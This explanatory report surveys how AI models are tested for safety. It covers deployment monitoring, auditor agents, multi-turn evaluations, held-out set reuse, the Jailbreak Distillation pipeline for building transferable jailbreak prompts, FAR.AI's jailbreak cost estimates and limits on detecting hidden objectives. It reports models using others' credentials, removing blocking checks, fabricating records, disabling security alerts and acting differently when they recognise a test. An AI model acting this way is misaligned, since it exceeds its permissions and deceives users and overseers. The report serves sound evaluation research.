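Observing real use gives a more direct estimate of how often a behaviour occurs, at least for the users and tasks observed. It can also reveal failures that nobody would have thought to test for. For example, one of OpenAI's agents disabled security alerts because it applied an instruction not to send Slack messages to monitoring notifications as well.

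Finding rare failures requires observing many sessions. If an agent misbehaves in one session in 100,000, OpenAI would have to monitor about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of detecting at least one case, or 500,000 if its monitor catches only 60% of cases. OpenAI also notes that safeguards can block an action before anyone learns what the agent would have done without them. If users give a new model different work, its failure rate may change for that reason alone.

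Replaying recorded sessions allows a fairer comparison between models. OpenAI takes conversations with identifying details removed and has several models continue each one from the same point. For agents, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and the recorded responses. But the recordings contain only situations that arose with earlier models. A new model that can work unattended for much longer may get into situations that no recording includes.

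Auditor agents can look for situations in which a model behaves unsafely. OpenAI gives its auditors a lot of computing power to change a task or its environment, observe what the model does and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. One confirmed case shows that the model can fail in that way, but not how often it does, because the auditor kept changing the scenario until something went wrong.

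*CART* (2026) compares this kind of search with replaying the same benchmark cases. The search produced a higher failure rate for every model tested. The increase was large for Claude, which had seemed fairly robust to the original prompts, and smaller for Grok, which had already failed many of them. An adaptive search usually makes more attempts than a replay, so the extra attempts may explain part of the increase. The models' ranking also depended on the measure. Grok failed more often than Kimi, but Kimi had the higher average risk score, which accounts for how serious a failure is.

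Auditors' scenarios are also artificial, and a model may notice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found that recognising a test influenced a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its automated audit transcripts.

### Anthropic's advice on designing tests

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic puts three steps first: developers should define what they want to measure before testing, check AI judges against human judgement, and report statistical uncertainty.

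A refusal rate is often the wrong thing to measure, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly but fail a user in crisis, who needs support and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. This matters for generalisation because a developer can improve the refusal score in an unfamiliar category by making the model refuse more of everything, and would notice this only by also testing harmless requests from that category.

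Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations. Business Standard describes Anthropic's approach, in which one AI model plays the user and responds to the tested model's answers. In one example, the user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal an intention to target vulnerable people. Cisco's results support this advice. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the 15 models Cisco tested had a gap of at least 15 points between single prompts and multi-turn attacks.

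Under Anthropic's scoring rule, one inappropriate reply fails the whole conversation. This makes sense because a user needs only one harmful answer, but it also makes longer conversations more likely to fail. If a model has a 1% chance of failing at each reply, it fails 9.6% of conversations with ten replies and 18% of those with 20. A judge's false alarms also fail more conversations as length increases. Developers should therefore compare models on conversations of the same length and check the judge's accuracy on whole conversations.

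Anthropic distinguishes tests of how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change, such as new safety training, caused that behaviour. It also suggests using new and varied test data, because a model may have seen published questions in training.

Some precautions make tests less realistic. After incidents in its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. This protects outsiders, but an agent may behave differently when it can go online.

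### How a held-out set stops being held out

When an auditor agent exposes a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and builds a new fixed test from it. It uses these tests to compare models and to check whether fixes work. If developers then train a model on similar scenarios until it passes, the test can still show whether the old failure has returned, but it no longer estimates how the model behaves in situations it hasn't been trained for.

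Suppose an auditor finds 20 kinds of failure in a model. The developer writes a test for each and retrains the model until it passes them all. The auditor then searches again with the same budget and finds 15 new kinds. The model's score on the fixed tests has risen from 0% to 100%, but the second search found only a quarter fewer kinds of failure than the first. The second search is better evidence of how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

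Luck can also make a fix look better than it is. Suppose an auditor tries 1,000 scenarios once each, and the model has a 5% chance of failing in any of them. It fails in about 50. If the developer makes those 50 into a test and runs it on the same model, the model will pass about 47 of them. If the developer had retrained the model in between, she might have credited the training. She can avoid this mistake by running each scenario several times before adding it to the test, and by running the finished test on the old model too.

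Reusing a held-out set can bias the score even if nobody trains on it, and the possible bias depends on how much the evaluator learns from each result. Suppose an evaluator tests ten versions in turn on the same 1,000 requests and learns only whether each version passed. If she chooses each version using only the earlier results, the ten she tests come from at most 1,023 possible versions. Dividing the risk δ among those possible versions raises Hoeffding's margin from 4.3 points to 7.3. If she learns the exact number of failures each time, the margin is about 18 points. If she reads the individual answers, the calculation gives no useful limit.

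Replication studies suggest that these worst cases aren't typical. An evaluator can still protect a held-out set with little effort by telling the developer only whether the model passed.

A developer who has overused a test set can measure how inaccurate its scores have become by testing the model on a new sample from the same source. This doesn't work for attacks, because attackers adapt their inputs to the model.

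### Renewing a benchmark

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, propose a way to replace an old benchmark of jailbreaks with little human work. In the single-turn version, they:

1. Took 200 harmful goals from HarmBench.
2. Ran four published attack programs against four small open models, which they call development models, to turn each goal into many candidate prompts.
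3. Counted how many of the development models each candidate got past.
4. Kept the 500 candidates with the highest counts.

They then tried these prompts on ten models that had not been used to build the benchmark. The prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for 500 randomly chosen candidates and 18.4% for HarmBench's original requests. A prompt that gets past several small models is therefore likely to get past other models too.

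The attack does not work on every model. Zhang and colleagues say that it succeeded more than 60% of the time against all 13 models in a wider test, but one of their tables gives a success rate of 7.0% for a variant of Llama 3. The ranking of models stayed fairly stable when they rebuilt the benchmark without any of the original prompts, with only about 4 of the 45 pairs among ten models changing order.

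Zhang and colleagues chose the most successful prompts, so the 81.8% success rate doesn't estimate how often models fail in use. This choice also makes models harder to tell apart, since most models fail on most of these prompts. The 95% intervals didn't overlap for 71% of pairs of models, compared with 87% when candidate prompts were chosen at random. Spreading the selection more evenly across the goals lowered the success rate to 73.3%, but gave intervals that didn't overlap for 84% of pairs.

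Rerunning the process produces new prompts, which helps if models have memorized the old ones. But unless someone adds new goals and attack programs, the new prompts come from the same mixture. They are also fixed before they reach the tested model. Even the multi-turn version is a script, because it includes replies generated by a development model. Zhang and colleagues found that one attack's scripts worked about as well on other development models as on the model that had generated the replies, so that attack, at least, didn't seem to depend much on the particular model's replies. They present their method as a complement to live red-teaming.

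### What it costs to break a model

FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a working attack. For a leaderboard it launched in July 2026, it combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into complete attacks. It ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, using harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one risk area.

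| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The number of attempts needed to find a universal jailbreak depends heavily on skill. For the same number of attempts, expert-guided search found about 12 times as many universal jailbreaks as random search on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

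For the two models that held up, the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak could be less than $14,200, if that figure is what the failed search cost. Suppose each dollar spent has the same small chance of finding one. If the average cost were exactly $14,200, a search costing that much would find nothing 37% of the time. The rule of three gives a 95% lower confidence limit of about $4,700 on the average cost. That is still 17 times the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 80 times the cost for Grok 4.5, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the models.

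The larger uncertainty is about attacks outside the toolkit. FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum. A model that fails can be broken with public methods that other developers already block, but a model that passes isn't necessarily secure. The first version leaves out complex and expensive attacks that adapt to the model. FAR.AI also didn't assess how useful the answers would be to a real attacker, and its costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools.

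A model without a universal jailbreak can still give harmful answers, because an attack that works on half of the requests in a risk area doesn't count as universal. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5, but Franco's strongest adaptive attack got harmful answers from it in 5.0% of searches.

### What does a failed search prove?

Bandana Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much a failed search should change someone's mind. It compares two possibilities, that the model is unsafe and that it is acceptably safe. Let q₁ be the probability that a search finds a failure if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the probability if it is acceptably safe. After n independent searches that find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

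[ (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) ]^n

In an example Kaur made up for illustration, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the search fails, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by 0.1/0.9, so they fall to a ninth of what they were. But if the search also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.15, so they fall by only a third. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a failed attack informative.

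The same formula works for a fixed list of prompts, with each prompt as one search. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on half as many. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, the odds that it is unsafe fall by only 23%. The model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much as a single run of the better search above that finds nothing. An adaptive attacker who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one search rather than 100, because the messages aren't independent.

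How far the odds that a model is unsafe must fall before release depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times as bad, and the odds start out even, they must fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, and 9,204 if it fails on 0.1%.

Kaur concludes that fixed prompts can't give useful evidence about very rare failures. If an unsafe model would fail on fewer than about 1.4 in 100,000 prompts, even 100,000 prompts without a failure wouldn't halve the odds that the model being tested is unsafe. This calculation assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one. If an acceptable model never failed, the limit would drop only to about 0.7 in 100,000, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on that assumption.

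Kaur says that a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure, assuming that an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts. This is true, but both results are evidence of safety. An unsafe model would fail about five times on average, so a single failure also suggests that the model is the safer kind. Kaur acknowledges this, but a reader of the abstract could easily think that a clean result outweighs proof of danger.

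The formula's accuracy depends on the estimates of q₁ and q₀. To estimate q₁, an evaluator needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the weakness. If nine out of ten searches on that model succeed, the 95% confidence interval for q₁ runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If q₁ is 55% and q₀ is 10%, a failed search on the new model only halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

The control may also be easier to break than the real target. Auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden flaw and test whether auditors can find it, have this problem. Redwood Research argues that neither auditing games nor current capability evaluations strongly support developers' claims that their alignment assessments are reliable.

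Repeating the search helps less if every search has the same blind spot. Under Kaur's formula, if a search that flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones finds nothing five times, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of about 59,000. But if 5% of unsafe models have a weakness that the search can never find, and its overall success rate is still 90%, the odds fall by a factor of nine after one failure and only 12 after five. Kaur requires independent repeats with a different operator or random seed, but operators who share the same tools may also share the same blind spots.

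### Can a behavioural test rule out a hidden objective?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that tests of this kind cannot verify some safety claims. A model that conceals a hidden objective in every test produces the same results as a model without one. In Kaur's formula, q₁ and q₀ are then equal, so a failed search gives no evidence either way. This concerns Seth and Sankarapu because AI laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that models have no hidden objectives. They accept behavioural tests as evidence for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability.

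Their argument is correct for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but tests might expose one that makes mistakes. Suppose 30% of models with a hidden objective conceal it perfectly, and a search exposes 90% of the others and never raises a false alarm. The search would miss 37% of models with a hidden objective, so if it finds nothing in a model, the odds that the model has one fall to 37% of their original value. Further searches could never bring the odds below 30% of that value. Behavioural tests therefore provide some evidence, up to a limit set by the share of models with hidden objectives that conceal them perfectly. That share is very hard to estimate, and it may grow as models get better at recognizing tests.

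Seth and Sankarapu want developers to also give outside evaluators access to evidence from inside the model. One source is a linear probe, which, like Fomin's classifiers, reads the model's activations. They cite a study in which such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. But a probe also needs validation on examples, which may differ from the deception that matters. Seth and Sankarapu say these internal methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

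### A worked protocol for one model

Suppose the developer has finished training a chat assistant and wants to test it before release. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends choosing the main outcomes in advance and reporting failures and null results as well as successes. She therefore writes down the following plan, and the results she would need to release the assistant, before anyone runs a test.

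1. She fixes the model version, system prompt, reasoning setting and safety filters. Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model card that showed how much a setting like reasoning could change a model's vulnerability.
2. She gives an independent evaluator four sets of data that she hasn't used in training or in earlier tests. They are 1,000 harmful requests from the same mixture as the training data, 300 from two harm categories that she left out of training, 500 harmless requests on related subjects, and 200 harmful goals for an attacker. The evaluator removes near-duplicates. In groups of ten similar requests with a correlation of 0.1 between results, 1,000 requests would be worth only about 526 independent ones.
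3. The attacker has the same access as a customer and gets 50 attempts per goal. As a comparison, the evaluator also sends 50 prewritten prompts for each goal.
4. The search for each goal ends when a person confirms an unsafe answer or when the 50 attempts run out. Nobody ends the whole test early because the results look good or bad, and nobody changes the model until it is over.
5. People label every answer to the first three sets, so those results don't depend on a judge. The attacks can produce 20,000 answers, so a judge screens them. A person checks each flag at once, and the search continues if the flag was wrong. People also label 300 randomly chosen answers that the judge didn't flag.
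6. The evaluator runs the same adaptive attack on an older model with known weaknesses, to check that the attacker is competent.
7. Auditor agents run three separate searches for one kind of misconduct, the falsification of records. They also run ten searches on a copy of the model that the evaluator has trained to falsify records.

The table gives some possible results, with 95% intervals, and what each would allow her to claim.

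| Test | Result | What she can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful requests | 4 of 1,000 unsafe | The model gives unsafe answers to 0.1% to 1.0% of new requests like these, with one try each. |
| Left-out categories | 18 of 300 unsafe | The rate in these two categories is about 4% to 9%. Other new categories could be better or worse. |
| Harmless requests | 35 of 500 refused | The model refuses about 5% to 10% of harmless requests like these. |
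| Prewritten attacks | 14 of 200 goals | At least 4% of goals like these fall to 50 prompts of this kind. |
| Adaptive attack | 24 of 200 goals | At least 8% of goals like these fall to this attacker within 50 tries. |
| Same attack on the older model | 170 of 200 goals | The attacker can break a weak model, so the lower rate on the new one isn't simply due to incompetence. |
| Auditor agents | nothing in 3 searches; 9 of 10 on the trained copy | The model probably doesn't falsify records as readily as the copy. She can't claim that it never would, or that it has no hidden objective. |

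The evaluator can report the attack results only as minimums, because the judge may have missed some failures. Even if people find nothing unsafe in the 300 unflagged answers that they check, up to 1% of all unflagged answers could be unsafe, which may be more than 100. A stronger attacker might also achieve more of the goals.

The adaptive attacker achieved ten more goals than the prewritten prompts did in the same number of attempts. To judge whether chance could explain this, an evaluator would need to know how many goals each attack achieved that the other didn't.

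Kaur publishes the exact counts along with the percentages. She reviewed nine public reports by AI developers and found only one rate of harmful answers reported with both the number of failures and the number of cases. Even when a report gives both numbers, the rate can be ambiguous. According to the model card for Claude 2, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of the responses were harmful.

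If the developer retrains the model to fix the 24 goals, she has to test the new version on new requests and goals, and run a new search. To allow for two rounds of fixes, she would have to set aside three times as much data at the start and keep two thirds of it unopened for the retests.
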